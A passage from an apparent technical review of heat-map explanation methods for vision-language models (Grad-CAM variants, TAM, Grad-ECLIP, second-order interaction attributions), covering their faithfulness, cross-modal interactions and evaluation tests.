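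Draelos and Carin also asked crowd workers to compare the two kinds of map on 250 pairs of a photo and an object class. For most classes, the workers found the Grad-CAM maps bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. For sofas, 80% of judgements favoured Grad-CAM on focus and 13% favoured HiResCAM. Yet the Grad-CAM maps, though more plausible, were less faithful to the model, because the network ended in one fully connected layer and only HiResCAM was exact for it. In chest scans, Grad-CAM made it look as if a model had detected lung problems from the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

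They conclude that overlap with an object's outline should never be used to test whether an explanation is correct. If a model recognises a train by its tracks, a faithful map would highlight the tracks and score badly.

### What disappears with the negative values

Selvaraju and colleagues set negative values to zero to show only the regions that support the chosen answer. When they left this step out, the maps sometimes also highlighted other things and located the object less accurately.

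The drawback is that a dark area can mean different things. In a map for "No", the white dog might be dark because it lowers the score, and the grass might be dark because it has no effect. A cell can also be dark because strong evidence for and against the answer cancelled out when the method added up the channels.

To show the evidence against an answer, Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the sign of every gradient and repeat the procedure. The second map highlights the regions that the first map set to zero. Removing these regions should make the model more confident in the answer. But software rescales each map's values separately, as it does with attention maps, so comparing the two maps doesn't show whether the evidence for or against the answer was stronger.

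This stretching also hides how strongly the model favours the answer. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photo of a dog and a cat imperceptibly, so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell from 0.40 to about 10⁻²⁰, yet the Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. They present this as evidence that the method is robust, but it also means that Grad-CAM can produce a convincing map for an answer to which the model assigns almost no probability.

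### Early tests on questions about images

A typical question-answering model in 2016 used a convolutional network for the photo and a recurrent network for the question, then merged their outputs and chose from about 1,000 fixed answers. To apply Grad-CAM, Selvaraju and colleagues took the score of one answer and traced its gradient back through the merged part to the last convolutional layer. For a photo of a fire hydrant and a question about its colour, the map for "red" highlighted the red lower part, the map for "yellow" highlighted the yellow cap, and the map for "yellow and red" covered the whole hydrant.

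The question can influence such a map only through the channel weights. The convolutional network in this basic design processes the photo without the question, so the activations A^k are the same whatever the question is. Because each channel has just one weight, a question about brown dogs could increase the weight of brown fur everywhere, but it couldn't favour the fur on the left over the fur on the right.

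Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM's maps with records of where people looked to answer the same questions. Over 1,374 question-image pairs, the rank correlation was 0.136, against zero for random maps. They also tested the maps' faithfulness to an image classifier by covering one patch of the image at a time and measuring the change in the classifier's score. Over 2,510 photos, these changes correlated weakly with Grad-CAM's maps (0.254), though more than with those from CAM (0.208) or guided backpropagation (0.168), which traces gradients all the way to the pixels.

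A map can be useful without being very precise. The same researchers trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search. It was only 82% accurate on a more balanced set of pictures. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the classifier was using gender. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added pictures of female doctors and male nurses, kept the total number the same and retrained the classifier, and its accuracy rose to 90%. The map suggested the hypothesis, but the retraining was much better evidence for it.

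### The randomisation test

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues proposed a minimum requirement for heat maps. A model's weights contain what it has learned, so a map that explains the model should change if the weights do. The researchers replaced the weights with random numbers throughout the network, cumulatively from layer to layer, and in one layer at a time with the others intact, then compared the new maps with the originals. A second test compared the original maps with those from a network trained on shuffled labels, so nothing in a picture predicted its label.

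Grad-CAM passed, as Draelos and Carin report, and so did plain gradients, but Guided Grad-CAM did not. Guided Grad-CAM, also from Selvaraju and colleagues, multiplies the Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map to add fine detail. The technical review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists both Guided Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation among the methods whose maps hardly depend on the model's parameters. Other researchers had found that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, which would explain why its maps look sharp even when the network has learned nothing.

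The result affects some of the original evidence for Grad-CAM. In one user study, 43 crowd workers looked at a map and had to say which of two objects it explained. They were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with guided backpropagation. In another, 54 workers judged from maps alone which of two classifiers was more reliable, and they favoured the more accurate one. Both studies used the guided version, so they don't show how well people would do with the coarser maps that passed the test.

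Passing the test proves only that a map depends on the weights, not that the dependence is correct. In the brown fur example, the Grad-CAM weight is the average of four learned numbers, so replacing them with random numbers would almost certainly change it. But the original map omits the channel that determined the answer.

Failing the test may also be less conclusive than it first seemed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the pictures and the task. It used pictures with several objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one model to name the digit and another to name the shape, so the two models' maps should highlight different objects. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this version, so it gave no reason to prefer either. When a picture contains a single object, a map that merely follows visible edges will highlight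 that object for any model, which could be why the original test was harder to interpret.

### Why transformers don't fit the recipe

Grad-CAM assumes a grid of cells and a set of channels, each of which detects some pattern wherever it occurs. A vision transformer instead produces a list of vectors, one per patch, and usually a *class token* that gathers information about the whole image. To apply Grad-CAM, one can remove the class token, arrange the 196 patch vectors of a small photo in a 14 by 14 grid, and treat each entry of the vectors as a channel. However, an entry does not necessarily correspond to one visual pattern, and attention has already mixed information from different patches.

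Grad-CAM can also give an almost blank map when it is computed from the final patch vectors of a standard vision transformer. The model classifies a picture using only the class token's final vector, so changing a patch's final vector doesn't affect the score, and the score's gradient with respect to that vector is zero.

*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the ways around these problems. It identifies six places in each transformer layer that a method could treat as the feature map. Two of them follow a normalisation step, which rescales each vector before the next operation. The last column of the table covers cross-attention layers, in which words draw on image patches.

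| Place in the layer | What it contains | Does it keep the image layout in cross-attention? |
|---|---|---|
| After the first normalisation | Token vectors before attention | Yes, for the image's own vectors |
| Attention weights | How strongly each token draws on the others | Yes |
| Output of each head | Weighted sums of value vectors | No |
| After the second normalisation | Token vectors that enter the feed-forward network | No |
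| Output of the feed-forward network | Changes to each token's vector | No |
| End of the layer | Token vectors after the last residual connection | No |

The weights can come from gradients averaged over all the patches or from the gradient at the class token alone. ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, has 12 layers, so six places in each layer and two kinds of weight already make 144 combinations. A method that uses attention heads can also remove negative values either before or after adding up the heads.

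Wall and colleagues drew maps for many of these combinations using a photo of a terrier that ViT-B/16 classified correctly. Some maps highlighted the dog, some highlighted its surroundings, and others looked almost like a negative of the dog's outline. Maps from the middle layers often looked more sensible than those from the last layer. One photo isn't enough to establish which version is most faithful, and Wall and colleagues don't claim it is. But someone who tries several versions and publishes the best-looking one could make the same model appear to use the dog or the background.

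To find out what researchers do in practice, they searched for papers in April 2026 and screened about 550 candidates from two open collections of conference papers and one journal. They found 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to a vision transformer, and read all of them:

- 101 cited only the original Grad-CAM paper or related methods made for convolutional networks.
- 26 justified a version for transformers or explicitly followed a source that had one.
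- 18 cited such a source without stating that they used its method.
- 17 cited only a software library.
- 13 cited nothing for the method.

The 26 papers contained 13 distinct methods. Of the 175 papers, 135 used the maps only as illustrations, 23 built them into a larger system, for example to choose which image patches to mask, and 17 used them for measurements. The search covered only part of the literature. A missing citation doesn't prove that a map is wrong, but readers can't reproduce or check a map without knowing which layer, numbers and gradients it came from.

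This problem also weakens comparisons between methods. Wall and colleagues point to a much-cited comparison in which Chefer and colleagues had to choose a version of Grad-CAM to compare with their own method. Chefer and colleagues read the last attention layer at the class token and described this as the best way they had found. When Grad-CAM does worse in such a comparison, the result applies only to the version tested.

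### One map per word from cross-attention

In a model like BLIP, there are fewer choices because, as the table shows, only the image's normalised vectors and the attention weights still have one entry per patch. Once a head has multiplied its weights by the value vectors and summed the results, it has one vector per word, which can't be mapped onto a grid of patches.

The attention weights are the more interesting of the two, because they form a table with a row for each word and a column for each patch. A method can take the row for "white" and make a map for that word alone. Wall and colleagues write this version of Grad-CAM with attention heads in the role of channels. For word j, patch i and head h, with a^h_ji as the attention weight and N as the number of patches:

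w_hj = (1/N) Σ_i ∂y/∂a^h_ji

L_ji = ReLU(Σ_h w_hj a^h_ji)

BLIP can also score how well a caption matches a photo. Suppose it receives the photo of the dogs with the caption "two white dogs", and we want a map of the word "white" for the match score. One head gives the white dog an attention weight of 0.8 and the brown dog 0.1, and its average gradient is +0.5. A second head gives them 0.2 and 0.7, and its average gradient is −0.3. The white dog gets 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.34. The brown dog gets 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.7 = −0.16, which the method sets to zero.

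The map for "white" doesn't highlight the brown dog that makes the caption false. It still looks right because it highlights the white dog. If we used the score for "no match" instead, the map might highlight the brown dog, so the choice of target can determine which dog the viewer sees.

Averaging the gradients causes problems here too. The attention weights in a row add up to one, so a word's attention to one patch can increase only if its attention to something else decreases. The average gradient describes the effect of increasing attention to all the patches together, and discards the differences between patches that would show where a shift of attention matters. Chefer and colleagues' method avoids this by using a separate gradient for every attention weight, much as HiResCAM does with activations.

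The choice of layer matters at least as much. *Align before Fuse* (2021) introduced ALBEF, a model with cross-attention whose version of Grad-CAM was the most widely adopted in Wall and colleagues' audit. Its maps come from the third layer of the part that combines image and text, which the paper describes as specialised in linking words to places. On RefCOCO+, a test of finding the object that a phrase describes, these maps were right in 58.5% of validation cases. Maps from the image encoder's last layer, with the similarity of image and text as the target, were right in 51.6%. The two versions differ in both layer and target, so the comparison doesn't show which caused the gap. A map also scores well if it finds the object that a person would pick, whether or not the model relied on that object.

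Wall and colleagues found in an example with BLIP that the map changed substantially with both the word and the layer. The problem of vanishing gradients also returns in late layers. If the matching score is computed from the text's class token, the last-layer attention of the word "white" can't affect that score, so its gradient is zero and its map is blank. One variant fills in the map by applying the class token's head weights to the attention of "white". But the blank map was correct, because the model did not use that word's attention in the last layer.

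Even where the gradients don't vanish, a Grad-CAM map for one word doesn't measure how much the score depends on the combination of that word and an image patch.

### Grad-ECLIP

CLIP has no cross-attention, but its similarity score has a gradient, so one can still apply Grad-CAM to its image encoder. *Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tried this first, using the second-to-last layer because the final patch vectors have no gradient, for the reason given above. The maps highlighted points unrelated to the caption.

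Their own method looks inside the attention step. They treat CLIP's image vector as approximately the sum of what each layer's attention adds to the class token. Grad-ECLIP then uses the value vectors as its feature map, and the score for patch i in a layer is

λ_i Σ_c g_c v_ic

Here v_ic is entry c of the patch's value vector. The gradient g_c measures how increasing entry c of the attention output would change the similarity between the photo and the caption. λ_i represents how strongly the class token draws on the patch. Grad-ECLIP therefore accounts for the value vectors, which an attention map leaves out, and for whether they raise the similarity.

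However, λ_i is a "loosened" version of CLIP's attention weight. Zhao and colleagues found the actual weights too sparse to make good maps, so they gave more patches a noticeable weight. This makes the maps fuller, but it can credit a patch that CLIP almost ignored. The sum over layers also treats later steps as linear, which they are not.

The same calculation at the text encoder's final token produces a score for each word. For a photo with the caption "A dog is playing with frisbee", the highest-scoring words were "dog" and "frisbee", and the map of the photo highlighted both. The photo's map depends on the caption only through the numbers g_c, which weight the entries of the value vectors. CLIP encodes the photo separately, so changing "two white dogs" to "a white dog and a brown dog" changes these weights but not the value vectors.

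### LLaVA-CAM and related methods

In *From Redundancy to Relevance*, Zhang, Quan and colleagues (2025) studied the layers of LLaVA's language model by combining attention weights with LLaVA-CAM, which traces gradients back from the answer. They found that information from the image tends to converge in the shallow layers and become more diverse in the deeper ones. To check this, they reduced the number of image tokens and measured the effect on question answering and captioning. That experiment changes the model's computation, so it is better evidence of what the model uses than a map alone.

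*Interpreting Social Bias in LVLMs via Information Flow Analysis and Multi-Round Dialogue* (2025) extends LLaVA-CAM. Its method computes the gradient of the answer's raw score with respect to the vectors in a layer, then averages the gradient over the sequence to get one weight per vector entry. It uses these weights to sum the entries of each image token's vector and removes negative values. It then combines the results from several middle layers so that the final result doesn't depend on just one.

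Grad-CAM averages gradients over the whole sequence, which contains words as well as image patches, so the weights it applies to the patches can come largely from gradients at the words. At the last layer, the extreme case, the score for the next word depends only on the last token's vector, so the gradient at every image patch is zero and all the weight comes from that token. The map then shows how closely each patch's vector resembles the pattern that would produce the answer, even though changing that vector would not affect the answer.

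*SurgXBench* (2025), a set of tests for models that interpret surgical images, applies Grad-CAM to the last layer of the language model. It cautions that the resulting maps may indicate where a model focuses while it generates text, but don't fully capture its reasoning.

*Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (2025) uses a different version to study how models read charts. Dong and Crisan multiply each attention weight by its gradient and keep a separate map for every layer and every token of the question. They therefore don't have to decide in advance which layer matters, but the viewer gets many maps and no rule for choosing among them. They admit that interpreting the results can be "more of an art than a science".

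### Token Activation Map

When a model writes a caption, the map for one word often resembles the maps for earlier words. In *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) show a photo of a table setting for which the map for "fork" also highlights the plate, because "plate" came earlier in the caption. They designed their method, TAM, to remove this overlap.

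It starts with the final vector of each image patch and multiplies it by the output weights for the chosen word. A patch gets a high score if its vector would make that word likely. Li and colleagues note that Grad-CAM reduces to the same calculation in this setting. This seriously limits the starting map for questions about a photo, because if a causal model receives the image before the question, the map for "No" is the same for "Are both dogs white?" and "Are both dogs brown?".

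TAM next uses the text by making a map for every earlier word in the prompt and the answer. It averages these maps, giving more weight to words closely related to the chosen one. It scales this average to match the chosen word's map as closely as possible, subtracts the scaled average from that map and removes negative values. Finally, it smooths the result with a filter that reduces isolated bright specks.

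Li and colleagues call the subtraction "estimated causal inference", but they don't test causes directly by changing the input and observing the effect. The subtraction removes whatever the maps have in common. If the model recognised the fork partly because it lay beside a plate, the plate was real evidence, and TAM would tend to remove it. In the answer "No, one dog is brown", subtracting the map for "dog" could likewise dim the brown dog in the map for "brown".

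When the open-weight model Qwen2-VL-2B captioned everyday photos, TAM's maps overlapped with the outlines of the named objects by 27.4%, compared with 21.2% for Grad-CAM. TAM's maps were also emptier for words such as "the", which shouldn't point to anything in the photo. The score combining both measures was 39.1% for TAM and 30.1% for Grad-CAM. Attention maps were almost empty for these words but overlapped with the objects by only 8.2%.

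Most of the improvement on objects came from the smoothing. Subtraction alone raised the overlap from 21.2% to 22.4%, and adding the filter raised it to 27.4%. Replacing the special filter with an ordinary blur gave 26.6%. Smoothing makes a patchy map look more like an object but adds no information about the model, so this part of the gain provides little evidence of what the model relied on.

Li and colleagues say that they measured plausibility instead of faithfulness. They argue that masking parts of the image takes too many runs and changes the generated text, which makes scores before and after hard to compare. Keeping the original answer fixed and measuring how its log probability changes would avoid the comparison problem. Draelos and Carin's objection applies to TAM's main results because they measure overlap with object outlines, so a map that finds the fork scores well even if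 the model guessed the word from "plate".

*Explaining Multimodal LLMs via Intra-Modal Token Interactions* (2025) describes a later method that also reduces interference from irrelevant words. To determine whether an earlier word is relevant, the method compares the model's ranked list of most likely words at that position with the list at the position being explained. For the image, it combines maps from several sizes of the same picture, which makes the highlighted regions more continuous.

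Some words don't correspond to a clear place in an image. Li and colleagues found that TAM's maps were less distinct for numbers than for objects, possibly because the model stores a number together with the object being counted. The word "both" in the question about the dogs is probably hard to map too, because it refers to a relation between two regions and a map can only highlight the regions themselves.

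## Can a heat map show how image and text work together?

A heat map gives each part of the input one score. Finding out whether an image part and a text part work together takes four outputs. Let i be an image part and t a text part, with 1 for a part that is present and 0 for one that something uninformative has replaced. If f is the model's output, the interaction is

I(i, t) = f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0)

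The interaction between an image part and a text part is the model's output with both, minus its output with only the image part, minus its output with only the text part, plus its output with neither. The last term is added because the two subtractions remove the output with neither part twice.

If the two parts are the whole photo of the dogs and the whole question, the probability of "No" might be 0.9 with both, 0.1 with only the photo, 0.5 with only the question and 0.1 with neither. The interaction is then 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.4, which is synergy. The two parts could instead be the photo and the caption "our white dog and our brown dog", with the question always present. If either one raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9, and having both leaves it at 0.9, the interaction is 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.5 = −0.4, which is redundancy.

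The size of the interaction depends on the scale used to measure the output. If the probability is 0.1 with neither part, 0.3 with either one alone and 0.9 with both, the interaction is 0.4. In log probability it is zero, because each part triples the probability whether or not the other is present.

### Three models with the same output

The three toy models below all output 1 when both parts are present. The gradients are calculated at i = t = 1, the input a heat map would explain.

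| Model | Formula | Neither | Image part only | Text part only | Both | Gradient for (i, t) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Additive | i + t − 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | (1, 1) | 0 |
| Either suffices | i + t − it | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (0, 0) | −1 |

The gradient of the multiplicative model with respect to i is t, which equals 1 here. For the additive model, the gradient is always 1. Both models therefore produce the same gradient map, with both parts coloured equally, although the parts depend on each other completely in the multiplicative model and not at all in the additive one.

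When either part suffices, the gradient for i is 1 − t, which is zero. The map is blank because each part makes the other unnecessary, even though both support the output. Covering up one part at a time doesn't help, because the output falls by 1 whichever part is covered in the first two models and doesn't fall at all in the last.

Some methods avoid the blank map by dividing the whole change in output among the parts of the input. Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along a straight path from an uninformative input to the real one. SHAP uses Shapley values, which average a part's contribution over all orders of adding the parts. If the starting input has neither part, both methods give each part ½ whether the output needs both parts (synergy) or either one is enough (redundancy).

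### Attention already scores pairs

An attention matrix is arguably not a single map, because it already contains a weight between "white" and the brown dog. Vo describes cross-attention as making the interaction between modalities explicit and local to specific layers. This is true of the routes information can take, and a weight of zero rules out a direct route in that layer.

However, all three toy models can share the same attention step. Suppose a word's vector contains t, and attention adds the patch's value i with a weight of 1, giving s = i + t. The models then differ only in the feed-forward network that follows. If it computes s − 1, the model is additive. If it also sets negative results to zero, both parts are needed. If it instead caps s at 1, either part is enough. The attention weight is 1 in all three models, but the interaction is 0, 1 and −1 respectively. Attention weights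 are also never negative, so they couldn't show redundancy, which is a negative interaction.

Attention can create an interaction between image and text, because the weight depends on both the word's query and the patch's key. But the weight alone doesn't show how that interaction affected the answer. Image and text can also interact without any attention weight between them. In LLaVA, the last token could draw on "white" and on the brown dog separately and combine them, even if the attention weight from "white" to the dog were zero.

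Grad-CAM maps for single words also account for whether a route affects the chosen answer, but they still fail on the toy models. As before, the gradient of the output with respect to the attention weight is 1 both for the additive model and when both parts are needed, and 0 when either part suffices. A high score for the word "white" and an image patch doesn't show how much the patch would have contributed without the word.

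A newer kind of pair score also follows indirect routes through the words a model writes before its final answer. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced VTRACE, which combines attention weights with value vectors and measures how well each token's contribution matches the change in the receiving token's vector. It then adds up all routes to the answer. In one example, a patch showing an officer's cap ranked 164th of 176 by its direct contribution, but 2nd when VTRACE included the routes through words such as "badge".

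However, each of these pairs consists of a sender and a receiver, and a flow from one to the other is different from their joint effect on the answer. VTRACE also sets negative contributions to zero.

A later step in VTRACE comes much closer to measuring the interaction. To put image and text scores on a common scale, it masks the image, the text and then both, and records the log probability of the original response each time. These three values and the one from the unmasked run are the four outputs in the interaction formula. But Yuan and colleagues use them to calculate a Shapley value for each modality, which equals its effect alone plus half of the interaction. Image and text would therefore each get 2 whether they each add 1 alone and have an interaction of 2, or each add 2 alone and have no interaction.

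This suits their purpose of ranking tokens. When a model correctly counted two dogs, two earlier methods had no image patches among their ten highest-scoring tokens, while VTRACE had seven. The ranking shows that the photo mattered, but it doesn't show the joint effect separately, because that effect has been split between the two shares.

### Second-order attribution for CLIP

Comparing two maps can show an interaction that isn't visible in one. In the toy models, the gradient for the image part with the text part present, minus the gradient with it absent, is 1 − 0 = 1, 1 − 1 = 0 and 0 − 1 = −1. These differences are the three interactions. Second-order attribution builds on this idea by measuring how an image feature's effect changes as a text feature changes.

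Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, derived such a method for CLIP and similar models. They begin with the same four terms, using a black image and a row of padding tokens as the uninformative inputs. For any differentiable model, the four terms equal a double integral of the mixed second derivative, ∂²f/∂x_i∂y_j, from the uninformative inputs to the real ones. Because CLIP's two encoders are separate, the double integral splits into one integral per encoder. This gives a score for each pair of an image feature i and a text feature j:

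A_ij = Σ_k (a − r)_i J_ki K_kj (b − q)_j

Here a and b are the real image and text inputs, r and q are the uninformative ones, and k runs over the entries of CLIP's output vectors. J_ki is the average sensitivity of entry k to image feature i along a straight path from r to a, and K_kj is the same for text feature j along the path from q to b. Summing over the features of one patch and one token gives that pair a positive or negative score.

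The scores of all pairs add up to the interaction between the whole image and the whole caption, apart from a numerical error from approximating the integrals with 50-step sums. The scores add up to CLIP's similarity score only if the three terms with uninformative inputs are close to zero, which Moeller and colleagues assume.

They tested the method on photos that contained two different objects, both named in the caption. The score between an object and its own name was positive in 97.1% of cases, and the score between an object and the other object's name was negative in 65.6%. CLIP's overall score for a caption therefore rises with matches and often falls with mismatches. For the caption "two white dogs", a method like this could give the pairing of "white" with the brown dog a negative score, which Grad-CAM would set to zero.

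Changing the caption provides better evidence than checking whether a score falls on the right object. Moeller and colleagues replaced one object in each of 100 captions with a plausible but wrong one. The score between the changed word and the original object's region decreased in 95.2% of cases, and in 74.1% of cases for a second set of captions generated from templates.

Grad-CAM also has a second-order version, Interaction-CAM, which Moeller and colleagues show is a special case of their method. The simplification makes it less accurate. With OpenAI's CLIP, the highest-scoring patch for a word lay inside the named object's box in 79.0% of cases with the full method and 54.6% with Interaction-CAM. Removing patches in the order of Interaction-CAM's scores lowered the similarity no faster than removing them at random.

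Moeller and colleagues usually calculate scores for the second-to-last layer, after most of the mixing between positions, so a pair of positions corresponds only roughly to a pair of input parts. The split into two integrals also requires separate image and text encoders. BLIP and LLaVA have mixed second derivatives too, but they can't use this shortcut because their image and text calculations depend on each other.

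In *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) compared this method with ordinary heat maps. They combined four pictures into one image and wrote a caption naming one to four of the objects shown. A method did well if it gave each word positive scores with its own object and negative scores with the rest of the image. A method that assigned scores at random would get 0.25.

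| Method | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Moeller and colleagues' method | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The test requires matching words to objects, which a single map for the whole caption cannot do, so some of the decline is inevitable. The decline is still a fair illustration of what such a map leaves out. Moeller and colleagues' method did poorly on another test, in which it had to find the sets of tokens with the highest and lowest similarity. Baniecki and colleagues think this is because it scores only patch-word pairs. It omits the effects of individual tokens and the interactions within the image or within the text.

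Even a complete table of pairs can miss an interaction among three inputs. The answer to "Are both dogs white?" depends on two image regions and the word "both". If a model's answer requires all three, the interaction between "both" and the brown dog is positive when the white dog is visible and zero when the white dog is covered. Some methods therefore average the interaction formula over many masked inputs.

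### A model built to separate interactions

A negative interaction can mean that two parts provide the same evidence, as in the toy model where either suffices, or that they conflict, as with "white" and the brown dog. In *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers*, Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026) try to separate these cases by training a model. They keep existing image and text encoders unchanged and add a layer, FL-I²MoE, that combines their outputs. The layer contains several small networks, or *experts*, and training encourages each to specialise in evidence from a single modality, in synergy or in redundancy. Another network sets how much weight each expert gets.

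To explain a prediction, the method selects the most important patches and words for an expert, using attention weights and gradients. It then masks pairs of them to estimate their interaction. For redundancy, it measures how much each part raises the expert's output alone (g_u and g_v) and how much the two raise it together (g_uv). If g_max is the larger of the separate effects, the score is

R = base / (1 + span), with base = max(0, min(g_uv, g_max)) and span = |g_uv − g_max|

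The method averages base and span over several masked contexts before dividing. In the toy models, R is correctly 1 when either part suffices and 0 when both are needed. But R is ½ for the additive model, which has no redundancy. Worse, R is also 1 when one part produces the whole effect and the other has none, because the formula uses only the larger separate effect. Choosing pairs from parts that already look important makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

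Kim and colleagues tested the scores by masking 5% of the candidate pairs, chosen at random or by score. The tasks were to identify a film's genre from its poster and plot, an app screen's type from a screenshot and a wireframe, and hate speech from a tweet's text and image. They measured performance on the film task with F1, which combines precision and recall, and on the other two with accuracy.

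| Task | No masking | Random pairs, synergy expert | Highest synergy | Random pairs, redundancy expert | Highest redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 0.6789 | 0.5703 | 0.5600 | 0.6136 | 0.5932 |
| App screens | 0.5479 | 0.5137 | 0.4795 | 0.5240 | 0.5171 |
| Hate speech | 0.7004 | 0.6796 | 0.6798 | 0.6839 | 0.6745 |

Kim and colleagues write that masking the chosen pairs consistently did more damage than masking random ones, but the results were practically equal for synergy in the hate-speech task. Most other differences were small, and they come from one trained model per task. Masking both parts of a pair also removes their separate effects, so a larger drop doesn't prove a stronger interaction. Because the fusion layer is new, its explanations describe the model that Kim and colleagues trained and wouldn't show how LLaVA combines a photo with a question.

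### What the impossibility theorems prove

Better scores for single parts might seem to be an alternative to scoring pairs. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit on what some of these scores can establish. Their main theorem covers methods with two properties:

- A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a set of baseline inputs.
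- It is *linear* if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would give it.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Suppose a user sees the scores for one input and wants to know how the output would change if one feature varied within a certain range, such as whether making a patch slightly darker would raise or lower it. The theorem requires that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline includes nearby values outside the user's range. The set of possible models must also include ones that show the behaviour in question within the range and follow simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet this last condition.

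Under these conditions, a model can have any score for that feature whatever its behaviour within the range the user cares about, because its behaviour outside that range can change the score. No rule based only on the scores can therefore guarantee better results than guessing. If the user has to choose between two behaviours, the guaranteed rates of recognising each one add up to at most 1, as they would for a coin toss.

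The theorem describes the worst case in a large set of models. It doesn't prove that SHAP is wrong about a particular trained network, and knowing more about the network could make the scores informative. It also doesn't cover attention maps or Grad-CAM, which are not complete in general. The plain gradient isn't complete either, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can always be used to determine whether the output is sensitive to a feature within a small enough range. The theorem is also about how a model responds to changes in its features, not about cross-modal interaction.

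Their experiments suggest that the problem extends beyond contrived models. They trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, then used the scores to predict how the output would respond to changes in a feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images all the methods did about as well as guessing.

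In a result closer to the toy models, *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can fail on very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, whereas scores for groups of features can succeed.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly. This can take many queries. They calculate that about 20,000 would be enough to detect whether a 5% change in any of ten pixels alters the output by more than 1%, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. The calculation assumes a limit on how quickly the output can change.

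### The case against separate maps

Agarwal argues that researchers should stop relying on single-modality explanations for multimodal models. The toy models support the central claim, because separate scores for image and text can't distinguish a joint effect from the sum of two separate effects. The position paper's own evidence is weaker because it consists mainly of illustrations. In one, a tiny change to a photo of a white dog beside a bicycle didn't change the model's caption, but it moved "memes" above "puppy" and "labrador" in the explanation. This shows that an explanation can be unstable, but not how often that happens. In the pneumonia example, withholding the X-ray could reveal that a model relies on the notes alone, without the need to measure how image and text interact.

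Agarwal also proposes three requirements for multimodal explanations. *Granger-style modality influence* concerns what happens to an explanation when one modality is removed. The paper describes this as a test of how removing one modality changes the explanation of another, but its formula compares the explanation of a modality with and without that same modality:

ΔE_m ≥ α Δf_m − β

Here, Δf_m is the change in the model's output when modality m is removed, ΔE_m is the change in the explanation of m, and α and β are constants. Agarwal intends this condition to expose explanations that overstate or understate a modality's role. But the condition sets only a minimum for ΔE_m, so if removing the X-ray leaves the output unchanged, the explanation can still change by any amount and meet it.

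*Synergistic faithfulness* tests one modality at a time, with the others intact. It requires that the output stays nearly the same when only the highlighted parts of that modality remain, and changes substantially when those parts are removed. The additive toy model has no synergy but still passes, because removing either part lowers its output by 1. When either part alone is enough to produce the output, an explanation that correctly highlights both parts fails, because removing one of them doesn't change the output.

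*Unified stability* requires explanations to change little when the input changes slightly. The "memes" example would fail this requirement, but a map that never changes would satisfy it.

Agarwal also calls for artificial tasks in which each modality's true contribution is known. Some of these tasks would have to provide the same evidence in both image and text, because a benchmark that always requires both would never show that a method leaves redundant parts blank.

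## Do the maps match what models rely on when they are tested?

Researchers can test a heat map by covering parts of the image. If the brown dog is the brightest part of the map for "No", covering the dog should lower the probability of "No" more than covering the grass does. Researchers can also cut connections inside the model, compare the map with an expert's drawing, or check whether people who see the map understand the model better. A map can pass one of these tests and fail another because the tests measure different things.

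### Deletion and insertion tests

A *deletion test* masks the image a little at a time, starting with the patches that the map scores highest, and records the probability of the original answer after each step. An *insertion test* starts from an uninformative image and restores the patches in the same order. If I is the image, T the question, f the probability of the answer and I_k the top-scoring fraction k of the patches, the two scores are

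deletion = ∫₀¹ f(I without I_k, T) dk

insertion = ∫₀¹ f(only I_k restored, T) dk

Each integral is the average probability over all the steps. A good map should have a low deletion score, because the probability falls early, and a high insertion score, because it recovers early. Researchers often subtract the deletion score from the insertion score to get a combined score.

These scores depend on how the model responds, so they are better evidence of faithfulness than overlap with an object's outline. But they have weaknesses, even for image-only models. A half-masked photo is unlike anything in the training data, so the probability may fall because the photo looks strange, regardless of what the mask hides. The tests also use only the order of the patches, so a map that scores the brown dog slightly above the grass does as well as one that scores it far above.

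*Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy* (Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2026) uses an extreme case to show a more basic problem that arises with two modalities. Suppose a model is certain of the answer from either the image or the text alone. Its probability for that answer stays at 1 however much of the image disappears. Every map therefore gets a deletion score of 1, the worst possible, and an insertion score of 1, the best possible, whether it highlights exactly the right patches or ranks them at random. The combined score is always zero. The photo with the caption "our white dog and our brown dog" would come close to this case.

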